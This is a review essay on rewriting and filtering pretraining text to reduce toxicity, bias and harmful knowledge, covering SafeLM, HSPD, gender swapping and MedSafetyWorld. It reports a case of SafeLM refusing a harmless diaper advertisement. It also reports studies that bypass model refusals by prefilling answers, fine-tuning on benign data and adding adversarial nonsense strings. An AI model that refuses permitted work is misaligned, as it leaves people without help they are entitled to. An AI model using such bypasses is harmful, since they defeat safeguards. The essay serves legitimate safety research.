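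Staying close to real text also keeps the rewritten posts varied. Text that a model writes from scratch tends to be repetitive, and two of Gemini's invented conversations shared, on average, about three times as much wording as two original posts. The rewritten posts overlapped no more than the originals, to within a few per cent.

Rewriting text takes far more computation than swapping words. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the worst case it takes about a third as much computation as a full training run on the same data. This follows from the rule of thumb that producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each of a model's weights, while training on one takes roughly six. The ratio assumes that the rewriter is as large as the model being trained. A smaller rewriter needs less computation, and the developer can reuse the rewritten text for later models.

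A smaller rewriter is not necessarily worse. On a test of removing personal details such as identity numbers, small models found nearly as many as Gemini 1.5 Pro but also changed many harmless numbers. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, one small model found more personal details than Gemini 1.5 Pro and changed fewer harmless numbers. The SafeLM team used a rewriter larger than the model it was training (8 billion weights versus 1.7 billion), but only had to rewrite the pages that its classifiers had flagged.

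### Controlling the rewriter's choice of words

Telling a model to rewrite text politely does not always work, especially if the model is small. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds two controls to the instruction and calls the procedure hierarchical semantic-preserving detoxification (HSPD). A second model steers the rewriter away from toxic words as it writes, and a scoring formula then picks the best of several attempts.

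The second model is a small one fine-tuned on hate speech. At each step, the rewriter and this toxic model both assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If their probabilities are similar, the next token is probably innocuous, but if they differ, the sentence may have reached a point where hateful and polite text would continue differently.

HSPD first measures the overall disagreement, δ, for instance by how much probability would have to move to turn one model's predictions into the other's. It then squeezes δ into a number between 0 and 1:

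α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).

With δ = 0.1 this gives α = 0.09, and with δ = 1 it gives α = 0.41. The number α decides how many words to suppress and how strongly. If the vocabulary has V words, HSPD selects about αV of them, within fixed limits. It selects those for which log p_toxic − log p_base is largest, meaning the words that the toxic model favours most compared with the rewriter. The rewriter's score for each selected word i then becomes

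s′(i) = s_base(i) − α · |s_toxic(i)|,

where s is the raw score that a model gives a word before converting it to a probability. All other words keep their scores.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rewriter gives an insult a score of 6.0 and a neutral word 5.5. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the insult is e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as probable as the neutral word. If the toxic model gives the insult 8.0 and α is 0.41, the insult's new score is 6.0 − 0.41 × 8.0 ≈ 2.7. The neutral word's score stays at 5.5, which makes it about 16 times as probable as the insult. This method is a softer version of contrastive decoding, which adjusts the scores of all plausible words and rules out the rest. Shao and colleagues found that contrastive decoding often changed the meaning of the original text.

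HSPD repeats the process at several temperatures, a setting that makes the rewriter's choices more or less adventurous, and ranks the results. For an original text a and a candidate y,

Score(a, y) = λ(1 − t(y)) + (1 − λ) · s(a, y).

Here t(y) is the candidate's toxicity according to the Detoxify classifier, and s(a, y) is its similarity in meaning to the original. In the main experiments λ is 0.5, so a candidate with toxicity 0.05 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.875, while one with toxicity 0.20 and similarity 0.90 scores 0.85. With λ at 0.3, the second would score higher.

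Both this formula and the one from Jiang and colleagues balance cleanliness against faithfulness to the original text. The strict goal rules out any text that fails the test, however faithful it is, while the weighted score lets enough faithfulness make up for some remaining abuse. That trade-off may be tolerable for rudeness, but it would make little sense for instructions for making a poison.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hateful statements and fine-tuned existing models on the result. They found that rewritten text can change a model that has already learned to be toxic. Although they present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, they did not pretrain a new model, so they did not test what a model would be like if it had never seen the originals.

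The main measure is toxicity probability, the share of test prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic according to Detoxify, the same classifier that ranked the rewrites. HSPD cut the toxicity of GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, by two thirds, from 0.54 for the untreated model to 0.18. The paper reports this as a reduction from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best earlier methods. Three larger models from 2022 and 2023 started between 0.59 and 0.79 and ended between 0.13 and 0.16. GPT2-XL also became less toxic about disability, from 0.40 to 0.19, although the rewritten statements concerned only gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.

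Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on text rewritten using the instruction alone, without the toxic model, only reduced toxicity from 0.54 to 0.48. Adding the toxic model reduced it to 0.26, which rules out that fine-tuning on any rewritten text would have worked as well. The full procedure reduced it to 0.18, probably because it had more candidates to choose from.

This does not necessarily count against SafeLM, whose rewriter had only instructions, because the rewriter in the HSPD comparison had just 3 billion weights. Shao and colleagues found that the toxic model made almost no difference with a 7-billion-weight rewriter, because that rewriter followed the instruction well enough by itself. Today's rewriters are far more capable than either, so word-by-word control probably matters most to a developer who needs a rewriter that is very cheap to run.

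GPT2-XL became more polite, but its writing became less varied. Relative to their length, its continuations contained about half as many distinct three-word sequences as before. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly, from 31.8% to 30.8%, but it had little room to fall because guessing would be expected to score 25%.

### Bias has a mirror image and harm does not

Gender bias in a corpus lies in how the text treats one group relative to another, so swapping gendered words works without anyone judging individual sentences. Each word on the swap list has a natural opposite, swapping twice restores the original text, and a developer can check the result by counting.

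Harmful advice has no counterpart that a rewriter can swap in, the way "she" can replace "he". The earlier example advised telling a woman who wants to leave that you'll send the photos to her boss, and swapping its pronouns gives advice on blackmailing a man. A rewriter could turn the advice into a warning for victims, a note on the law or a refusal to help, and each would teach a model something different. Counting words also can't confirm that the new page is safe, so someone has to read it or trust a classifier to do so.

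Rewriting harmful pages is difficult partly because they are harmful for different reasons. A recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous because of its content, even if the writer disapproves of nerve agents. A souvenir postcard of a lynching contains no dangerous information, but it presents a murder as entertainment, and reframing it can correct that attitude while keeping the history. A forum reply that shows a jealous man how to track his ex-girlfriend's phone is harmful because someone is helping him, even if it contains only what the phone's manual says.

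SafeLM's tools suit some of these cases better than others. Recontextualisation can deal with the attitude in the postcard, and a refusal dialogue can show a better response to the jealous man. But neither the classroom lesson nor the warning is enough for the nerve agent text if the recipe stays in. The sensible edit would be to remove the recipe, which is closer to what Jiang and colleagues do with identity numbers.

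Most debiasing research is also about ordinary users and measures an average tendency over many sentences, although somebody could retrain a debiased model to be sexist. Safety researchers have to consider a person who wants one particular harmful answer and will keep trying. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the released SafeLM on harmful requests and answers, its ASR rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% with SafeBeam switched on. A low average ASR on standard test requests is therefore less reassuring than a low average bias score.

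### Changing conduct or withholding knowledge

Rewriting can aim to change a model's conduct, so that it declines to help a stalker. It can also aim to withhold knowledge from the model, so that it can't reveal how to make a nerve agent however someone phrases the request. For the first aim, the rewriter should keep the subject and show how to handle it, but for the second, the rewriter should remove the important facts.

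SafeLM was built to shape how a model behaves. Sam and colleagues say its rewritten pages are meant to ensure that the model "knows about" a topic while discouraging it from acting on it unsafely. They also tested whether models could tell harmful text from safe text, using a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal representations. The probe separated the two better when the new material had entered training earlier, especially when it included the markers. If anything, then, these models recognised harm more clearly, so ignorance of it was not what made them safer.

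Removing private information from training data is meant to keep a model from learning it. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues invented companies whose incoming chief executives were supposed to be secret. A model fine-tuned on the raw descriptions named the right person 26% of the time, while a model fine-tuned on the rewritten descriptions never did. The rewriter's task was easy because each secret was a name in a known place. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove because it is usually spread over many documents and can partly be deduced from harmless ones.

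Li and colleagues studied that problem in an artificial world of invented drugs and their good and bad effects. Saying that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. Saying that heart failure can be caused by drug B counts as harmful, since it would help someone who wants to give another person heart failure. They trained small models from scratch on different versions of the text and then taught them to refuse harmful questions. To get around the refusals, they either wrote the first word of the model's answer and let the model continue, or fine-tuned the model on benign data.

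| Treatment of the training text | ASR when the attacker starts the answer | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Rewrite the harmful statements as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not compared here |
| Remove everything about bad effects | close to 0% | close to 0% | 53.9% |

Rewriting did worse than filtering here, the reverse of the SafeLM result. This is likely because the harmful content in this world is a fact, and a warning such as "causing heart failure with drug B is dangerous" still states it. Many of the requests used to test SafeLM probably need less specialised knowledge, so a model's willingness to help matters more there. The rewrites here were also cruder than SafeLM's, because they followed a fixed pattern instead of explaining each case.

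Filtering did not work well either. The models could still use the permitted statement about drug B to work out which drug causes heart failure. Only removing every mention of bad effects prevented this, and it lowered accuracy on harmless questions by about 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues got a better result by keeping the filtered text and inserting a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage. This lowered the two ASR figures to 7.6% and 2.2%, and the models answered 75.0% of safe questions correctly. Those models probably still had the knowledge but had learned to notice when they were about to misuse it, so this is another way of improving conduct.

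A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with biological weapons should therefore not expect much from SafeLM-style rewriting. Sam and colleagues say their approach probably needs additional work for specific capabilities such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

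## Associations that survive the rewrite

After a program balances the pronouns that appear with "nurse", the word appears near "caring", "receptionist" and "ponytail" as often as before. These words are proxies, untargeted features that correlate with the targeted one. A model can learn much of the old stereotype from them, and a test that measures only pronouns won't detect it. Safety rewriting could fail in the same way if it removes slurs or instructions from a page but leaves the content that usually appears with them.

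### Word vectors without a gender direction

The best-known evidence of this failure comes from two methods meant to remove gender from word vectors without altering the training text. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined both in *Lipstick on a Pig*. The first, published by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, edits finished vectors. The second, published by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues in 2018, changes the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so that gender information collects in a single number in each vector, which users can then drop.

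Both methods define bias in the same way. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a "gender direction", and the bias of a word w is its projection on that direction:

bias(w) = w · (he − she).

A word leans male if this value is positive and female if it is negative. Bolukbasi's method sets this component to zero for every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". "Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", so it is no longer biased under this definition of bias.

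After its gender component is deleted, "nurse" is still close to the words it was close to before. The similarity of two words is the product of their gender components plus the similarity of everything else in their vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" and "receptionist" have vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.60 and gender components of −0.3 each. The gender components contribute only (−0.3) × (−0.3) = 0.09. Deleting them leaves 0.51, or 0.56 once the vectors are rescaled to length 1. The two words are still neighbours, and most of their other neighbours are also jobs that people associate with women.

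Gonen and Goldberg tested how much of the original bias these neighbourhoods preserve. They left out words such as "mother", took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 most strongly female, and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

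| | Edited vectors: before | after | Changed loss: ordinary training | new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups match the original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original leaning | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Names of professions that had originally leaned more male still tended to have more nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male. The correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of such neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 with edited vectors, and from 0.82 to 0.79 with the new loss.

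In practice, they worry about software that connects one implicitly gendered word with another. A program trained on past hiring decisions to sort job applications could learn to favor the vocabulary of male applicants without ever using "he" or "she". The tests show only that the information needed to do this remains, not that any program uses it. Some of the surviving associations may also be harmless. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" may both be associated with men, but the link between them might have little to do with gender.

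### The same tests on rewritten text

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues adapted these tests to vectors trained on text with swapped gender terms. The problem remained after swapping pronouns and other listed words, so it does occur with rewritten text. Pairing and swapping first names did reduce the clustering, which suggests that editors can remove more of a bias by treating more of its proxies.

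Some associations changed little. One test measures how much more closely male names are linked to career words, and female names to family words, than the other way round. On news text, the effect size was 1.74 without treatment, 1.79 after plain swapping and 1.45 after swapping with name pairing. A similar test links men with mathematics and women with art, using words such as "he" and "sister" instead of names. Its effect size fell from 1.32 to 0.67 with plain swapping and to −0.19 with name pairing. Swapping had much more effect on the words in the swap list than on the names.

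### Bias inside models that give unbiased answers

Researchers can inspect word vectors directly, but for full language models they need probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal representations. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed versions of BERT that had been made less biased and found that the bias was usually easier to detect in their internal representations than before.

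The bias was a shortcut, not a social prejudice. The models had to judge whether one sentence implies another. In the standard training data, the answer is usually yes when the sentences share their words, so models learn to answer yes whenever the words overlap. For example, they wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor.

The debiasing methods reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut would get right. In one, a weak model that relies on the shortcut first gives the correct answer a probability p_b. The main model, which gives it a probability p_m, then trains on the loss

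−(1 − p_b)^γ · log p_m.

With γ = 2, an example that the weak model finds easy (p_b = 0.9) has a weight of 0.01, while one it is unsure about (p_b = 0.5) has a weight of 0.25. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where the shortcut does not work.

In one comparison, the best version of this method raised accuracy on trick pairs with overlapping words from 38.9% to 75.3%. But the probe's accuracy at detecting the overlap also rose, from 88.8% to 93.6%. A second measure, which also accounts for how much data the probe needs, rose from 3.2 to 4.8. Increasing γ, which strengthens the debiasing, made the shortcut even easier to detect.

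In six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, models that resisted the shortcut better also tended to encode it more clearly, but several of these correlations were weak. On one dataset, two debiased models encoded the overlap less clearly than ordinary BERT did.

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that debiasing can avoid this side effect. Its training method brings together the representations of examples with the same answer but different shortcuts, and separates those with different answers but similar shortcuts. On the second measure, the score for overlap fell from 3.29 in ordinary BERT to 2.79, whereas three earlier methods had raised it to between 3.68 and 4.34. The probe still detected overlap 85.4% of the time, so the method reduced the information about overlap but did not come close to removing it.

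Removing the association may not be the right goal. A model may need to notice overlapping words in order to discount them, and Mendelson and Belinkov say that a more readable bias isn't necessarily bad. Similarly, in safety rewriting, Sam and colleagues found clearer recognition of harm inside their models. This is an advantage if the models are supposed to decline harmful requests, and a failure only if the developer wanted to withhold the knowledge.

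### Learning only from what the editor changed

An edit can also teach a model to rely on the wrong words. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) studies small edits that reverse the correct answer, unlike gender swaps, which leave it the same. In one example, a lady's two children are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from this, but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. A model trained only on such pairs can get every answer right using only the verb. It may then miss the error when the edit changes "two children" to "three children" instead.

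They proved a version of this for a linear model. Some features predict the answer dependably, while others predict it only in the training data. If an editor changes all the dependable features whenever the answer changes, the model learns to ignore the undependable ones. If the editor changes only some, training can't distinguish the remaining dependable features from the undependable ones, and the model gives little weight to either. Under their assumptions, training on the edited examples is worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the dependable signal.

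Their experiments with RoBERTa showed a similar effect. This table shows each model's accuracy on two kinds of edits after training on 1,400 examples.

| Training examples | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% |

The damage varied with the kind of edit and the dataset. Training on replaced phrases, a broader kind of edit, worked well on both tests. Training on replaced words in a second dataset improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested. Mixing several kinds of edit also helped models handle a different dataset, so variety seems to matter more than the number of edited examples.

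Safety rewriting does not usually present a harmful page and its rewrite as a labelled pair, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But a model can also learn to refuse for the wrong reason. When Li and colleagues asked SafeLM to write an advertisement for a comfortable diaper, it refused on the grounds that it could not promote products, "especially those related to children's products". Perhaps it had learned to treat any mention of children as a sign of danger. SafeLM's later fine-tuning could also have caused the refusal, since the example does not separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of earlier training.

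### Implicit bias in recent models

Recent chatbots show a similar gap between the bias that developers have targeted and its proxies. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan et al., 2026) tested models with questions that have no answer in the text. In one, a man is helping another man remember a gala. The model has to say which man has trouble remembering things, and the correct answer is "unknown". The explicit version calls one man old and the other more youthful, while the implicit version calls them Person A and Person B and mentions that A has wrinkles and B has smooth skin.

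They took candidate cues from a database of common-sense associations and kept the 60 of 140 on which human annotators largely agreed. They also discarded questions for which a cue was relevant evidence, such as who walks faster when the cue concerns walking. Model scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

Eight open-weight models averaged 0.05 on explicit questions and 0.31 on implicit ones. They correctly answered "unknown" to 87% of the explicit questions but only 27% of the implicit ones. When the cues were irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, every model answered at least 93% of the questions correctly, so the new question format did not cause the drop in accuracy.

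Three small commercial models did better. On implicit questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10, GPT-5-mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. GPT-5-mini still guessed more often than it answered "unknown", but its guesses did not consistently follow the stereotype.

The open-weight models were least biased about gender, the kind of bias researchers have studied most, and most biased about caste, with an average score of 0.60. Adding instructions to be fair and five worked examples to the prompt lowered the average over all groups to 0.06. The average for caste was still 0.23, so progress on one kind of bias evidently does not guarantee progress on another.

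Other studies have found the same gap with word-association tests. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models showed no bias when asked directly but usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues, in which larger models tended to show more implicit bias.

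Such tests may not predict how a model would treat people. According to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), psychologists have long disagreed about what the human version measures, and much of the effect could come from which words occur together in ordinary language. That would make the tests more relevant to someone editing a corpus, because the edit is supposed to change which words occur together.

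None of these studies isolates the effect of rewriting training text. The models' developers used many methods, probably mostly after pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) gives some evidence that later methods miss the most persistent associations. It examines harmless habits, such as a model naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. In one open model, most of the habits that persisted when the question changed were already present after pretraining. Fine-tuning reduced the persistent habits by 4.5 percentage points and the others by 10.3. If social stereotypes behave similarly, this supports editing the pretraining text, provided the edit also covers the proxies.

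### Harmful answers from harmless facts

A model may be able to infer what a safety edit removed from the training data by using what remains. In a paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Li and colleagues argue that models can combine apparently harmless knowledge and abilities into unsafe behaviour. They designed MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs and effects, to test this.

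Filtering removed the statements that start with a bad effect and name a drug that causes it. Statements that start with a drug still taught the model that drug B leads to heart failure, and statements that start with a good effect still taught it to go from an effect to a drug. Combining the two is enough to answer the harmful question.

The models did combine them, because luck can't explain the 30.6% success rate that attackers achieved after filtering. The world has 10,000 drugs, and about 13 of them cause a given effect on their own, so a drug chosen at random would be right about once in 750 tries.

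This is a harder problem than leftover gender cues. After removing the link between "nurse" and "she", an editor can address first names and then other proxies, and each step may reduce the bias further. But an editor can't tell patients that drug B leads to heart failure without also revealing a drug that leads to heart failure.

In MedSafetyWorld, the model only has to reverse one fact to give a harmful answer, whereas planning a real attack would normally require many facts and practical skills. But the models had only 135 million weights, and larger models are generally better at combining facts. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a commercial model would behave, but the experiment shows that a model trained on text with no harmful statements can still give harmful answers.

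Li and colleagues found a related weakness in SafeLM, which learned from real web text. SafeLM refused nearly all direct harmful requests. But when they supplied the beginning of a compliant answer, it continued with unsafe content 60.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary model whose safety training came only after pretraining. The ordinary model had learned from a different corpus about a sixth of the size, so this comparison can't measure the effect of rewriting. SafeLM's results do show that a model trained partly on rewritten text can pass a direct test and still produce the behaviour the test was meant to rule out.

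Their own method of inserting verdicts, Safety Reflection Pretraining, also ends the text after an unsafe passage. Combined with matching fine-tuning, it reduced the rate to 7.5%. Most of that improvement came from the fine-tuning, which reduced the rate to 17.7% without any verdicts in the pretraining text. Without the fine-tuning, verdicts in the pretraining text didn't help against this attack, and the rate was 65.5%. Even a successful change to pretraining text may need later training that uses it.

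### Hostile claims in polite language

If the same tool guides an edit and measures its results, the measurement can miss what survives the edit. In the HSPD pipeline, the Detoxify classifier helps to choose among rewrites and then scores the models trained on them. If Detoxify fails to detect some form of hostility, the pipeline can select rewrites that contain it, and a model trained on those rewrites can learn it and still score well.

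Most of HSPD's measured success does not come from choosing among rewrites. GPT2-XL's toxicity fell to 0.26 even when Shao and colleagues rewrote each text only once. When they chose among three rewrites, it fell only to 0.28, because the ranking also rewards similarity to the original. But all of these scores come from Detoxify, so they miss any hostility that it fails to detect.

The reward for similarity adds to this concern. Suppose an abusive post claims that members of some minority are thieves. One rewrite removes the slur and politely states that people from this group often steal. Another calls the claim a prejudice. With invented numbers, the first might have a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.85, and the second a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.60. With equal weights, the rewrite that keeps the accusation scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.79.

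Some of the rewritten texts that Shao and colleagues print have this problem. In one, a bookseller describes feeling uneasy whenever a black man enters the shop. The language is calm, but the text still presents black men as a threat. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers misjudge context and that someone could use detoxification to make harmful statements look safe. They also say their analysis of text quality relies mainly on automatic measures and needs more systematic human evaluation.

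An independent judge would help, but researchers would still have to decide what it should check for. Li and colleagues used one model to label their training text and another to judge the answers. They also counted how often a model failed to refuse. When they added a string of nonsense words chosen to defeat refusals, the ordinary model failed to refuse 89.9% of one set of harmful requests, but the judge rated only 21.2% of its answers unsafe. Neither figure would show whether the model associates black men with danger.

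A model trained on the bookseller's text would probably learn that association, because it learns which words and ideas go together, and removing insults does not separate "black" from "uneasy". Recontextualisation should do better because it can explain why the bookseller's fear is unfair, but it still puts the same words close together. We would need experiments to find out whether the explanation outweighs the association.

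Experiments on safety rewriting have shown, at least in an artificial world, that models can recover harmful answers from facts that an edit leaves in place. The claim that polite rewrites pass on hostile beliefs is still an inference. It is a fairly strong one, because a hostile claim about a group is itself a social bias, and bias researchers have found that such associations can survive when the most obvious words change.

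## What information is lost or distorted

More extensive edits remove more of a text's old associations, but they are also more likely to remove something worth learning. A rewrite can make a true sentence false, hide a real difference between groups, erase the way some people write, or leave out detail and tone. Some losses are intended, such as when developers remove a recipe for a nerve agent.

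### False statements

A program that swaps gendered words turns "she has hot flashes because of menopause" into "he has hot flashes because of menopause". Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*. Sun and colleagues give another, in which "she gave birth" becomes "he gave birth". Both new sentences are grammatical, so the part-of-speech tags that prevent mistakes with "her" don't prevent these.

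*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a check of 500 gender-swapped sentences, of which 22 (4.4%) were incorrect. Most of these had a mismatched pronoun, such as "she" for the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia, who is a man. The share of false statements is probably higher, because a reader can't tell that a swapped sentence about an unfamiliar person is wrong unless something in it looks odd.

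Xie and colleagues were stricter when they built their coreference test. They counted a swap as invalid if it contradicted common knowledge, for example by changing the gender of a historical figure, or if it changed the meaning enough to make the right answer different or unclear. Nobody can check a whole pretraining corpus by hand this way.

Safety rewriting can also introduce false statements, sometimes on purpose. In their experiment with invented companies, Jiang and colleagues told the rewriter to replace the secret names of incoming chief executives with other specific names rather than blanks. Samuel Chen, for example, became Isabella Rodriguez. This keeps the secret, but a model trained on the new text could confidently give the wrong name.

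They also had a rewriter remove passwords and other private data from 1.2 million lines of code. It sometimes replaced a variable name with a meaningless string, which can break a program. Such mistakes were fairly rare. Automatic checks can find them in many programming languages, but there is no equally dependable check for a rewritten page about history.

### Real differences between groups

After CDA, any word that is not on the swap list appears equally often with "he" and "she". Developers want this for "nurse", but it also happens to "menopause" and "prostate". They can leave sentences with such words unswapped, but then someone has to decide which differences are real. A word list helps less with law and history. CDA turns the true sentence "Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971" into a false one about Swiss men, and the model is trained on both equally often.

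Even stereotyped associations contain some real information. Sun and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Caliskan and colleagues found that word vectors tended to link an occupation more strongly with women when women made up a larger share of that occupation in the United States. Other researchers have used word vectors to track changes in women's participation in the workforce. Swapping gendered terms throughout a corpus deletes this information.

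Debiasing deliberately discards some information. A developer may balance the pronouns near "nurse" so that the model won't default to treating a particular nurse as a woman, accepting that the pronouns no longer reflect who works as a nurse. Ideally, the model could still report that most nurses are women, but simply swapping gendered words also turns "most nurses are women" into "most nurses are men". Balancing only the pronouns and leaving explicit statistics alone would lose less.

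Safety rewriting could also blur differences in risk. Maini and colleagues designed their instructions to make the rewriter put disclaimers before sensitive ideas. If a page about cannabis and a page about fentanyl get equally serious warnings, a model may not learn that fentanyl is far more likely to kill. Their results don't show whether this happens.

### Voices that classifiers mistake for abuse

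In 2021, two teams found that making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling text by and about minorities. Both teams relied on toxicity labels or classifiers, which developers also use to decide what training text to rewrite, though neither team rewrote any.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to make a medium-sized GPT-2 less toxic. One continued its training on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. Two steered it away from toxic words as it wrote, and the last had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic. The researchers then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

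They measured this on harmless tweets in African-American English, on versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English. With the other steering method at its strongest, it was almost 400 times as high.

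Crowdworkers also compared the treated models with untreated GPT-2 on 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect. All the treated models wrote less toxic text. But when the tweet was in African-American English, their continuations scored worse on topic, fluency and style, and they all tended to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Because much abuse targets minorities, words such as "gay" are also common in comments that really are toxic. A model trained on these labels to avoid toxicity therefore learns to avoid the dialect and the words too. Some of the rise in perplexity occurs because the treatments used website comments and the tests used tweets, but that difference should affect both dialects.

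Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested filtering pretraining text, which is closer to the subject here. They made three versions of a large web corpus by removing every document that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They trained a 1.4-billion-weight model on each version and compared its loss, the average −log p, with that of a model trained on the full corpus.

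The model trained on the full corpus predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, yet filtering worsened predictions of that text the most. Filtering also widened an existing gap between the losses on tweets in African-American English (5.53) and White-Aligned English (4.77).

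The classifier also scored the filtered models' output poorly. When strongly detoxified models produced continuations that it scored as very likely toxic, human raters found most of them harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. The classifier rated this model's continuations of tweets as more toxic when the tweets were in African-American English, but human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects.

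Unlike Xu and colleagues, they found almost no loss of grammar or coherence, though they tested this mostly on ordinary web text. A model can therefore still write fluently after becoming worse at text about particular groups.

Both teams' models are small and old by today's standards, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current systems. But the problem comes from the labels, and a larger model that learns from the same labels could have the same problem. SafeLM's pipeline gives each page the higher of two classifiers' scores, so a mistake by one classifier can send a harmless page to the rewriter. Maini and colleagues used nine tests of general ability, on subjects such as science, arithmetic and trivia, which probably wouldn't reveal a weakness in a dialect.

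Rewriting would do different damage from filtering, because a rewriter may keep a page's subject but replace the writer's language with its own. In African-American English, "he be working late" means he regularly works late. A rewriter that "corrects" this to "he is working late" changes the meaning as well as the dialect.

### The Duluth postcard

Maini and colleagues present their rewrite of the Duluth postcard page as an example of keeping information while making it safe. Comparing the original caption with the excerpt they print from the rewrite shows how much of the history is left.

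| | Original caption | Printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A postcard | A postcard |
| Event | Lynchings | Lynchings |
| Date | 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| Place | Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| Victims | Three Black people | "some people" |
| Scene | Two hanging, one on the ground | People hanging from trees |
| Use of such postcards | Popular souvenirs | Missing |
| Cause | Missing | Racism and a lack of understanding |
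| Moral judgement | Missing | Hurtful, sad and wrong |

The rewriter invented the trees, probably because they are common in accounts of other lynchings. The mob in Duluth hanged the men from a light pole. The added explanation is sound, but it would fit almost any lynching. Neither text names the victims, Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie, or mentions the rumour of rape that led to their deaths.

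Perhaps the worst loss is the fact that people bought and kept such pictures as souvenirs, which shows how widely Americans accepted these murders. The parent speaks only of "some people" who did hurtful things. The rule that every sentence must be safe on its own may contribute to this vagueness, because a plain description of the photograph would probably break that rule.

Some of what disappeared was worthless, such as the website's invitation to register and post a comment. The printed example ends with a note that the conversation continues, so later lines may restore some of the facts. A model might also learn the date from other pages. But other pages about the lynchings are likely to trigger the classifiers too, and the rewriter could then remove the same details from many of them.

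### Changes in tone and meaning

Removing abuse while keeping the meaning is difficult even for short texts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, compared several rewriting systems on 671 toxic sentences. They used a classifier to judge whether each rewrite was non-toxic and another program to score how closely its meaning matched the original.

| Rewriter | Non-toxic results | Similarity to the original (out of 100) |
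|---|---|---|
| DetoxLLM | 95% | 59 |
| YOPO | 82% | 89 |
| People | 96% | 77 |

DetoxLLM learned from ChatGPT's rewrites, which tended to replace whole sentences. It was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had trained on a different dataset. Still, the human editors removed about as much toxicity and kept much more of the meaning, so removing the toxicity did not require losing as much meaning as DetoxLLM did.

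In the 4chan experiment, Jiang and colleagues told their rewriter to preserve facts and colloquial flavour and to add no opinions, but one of their examples comes close to reversing a speaker's point. In the original, the poster accuses someone of wanting foreigners to swamp the country. In the rewrite, the poster tells that person, "It seems as though you are concerned about immigration". A model trained on the rewrite would learn false information about who believes what.

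In another example, an abusive poster claimed that nobody on the left in England voted for Brexit. That is false, since many Labour supporters did. The rewriter removed the abuse and kept the claim, which now reads like the result of a poll. Crude language can be a clue that a source is unreliable, so removing it without correcting the claim may make a falsehood more convincing.

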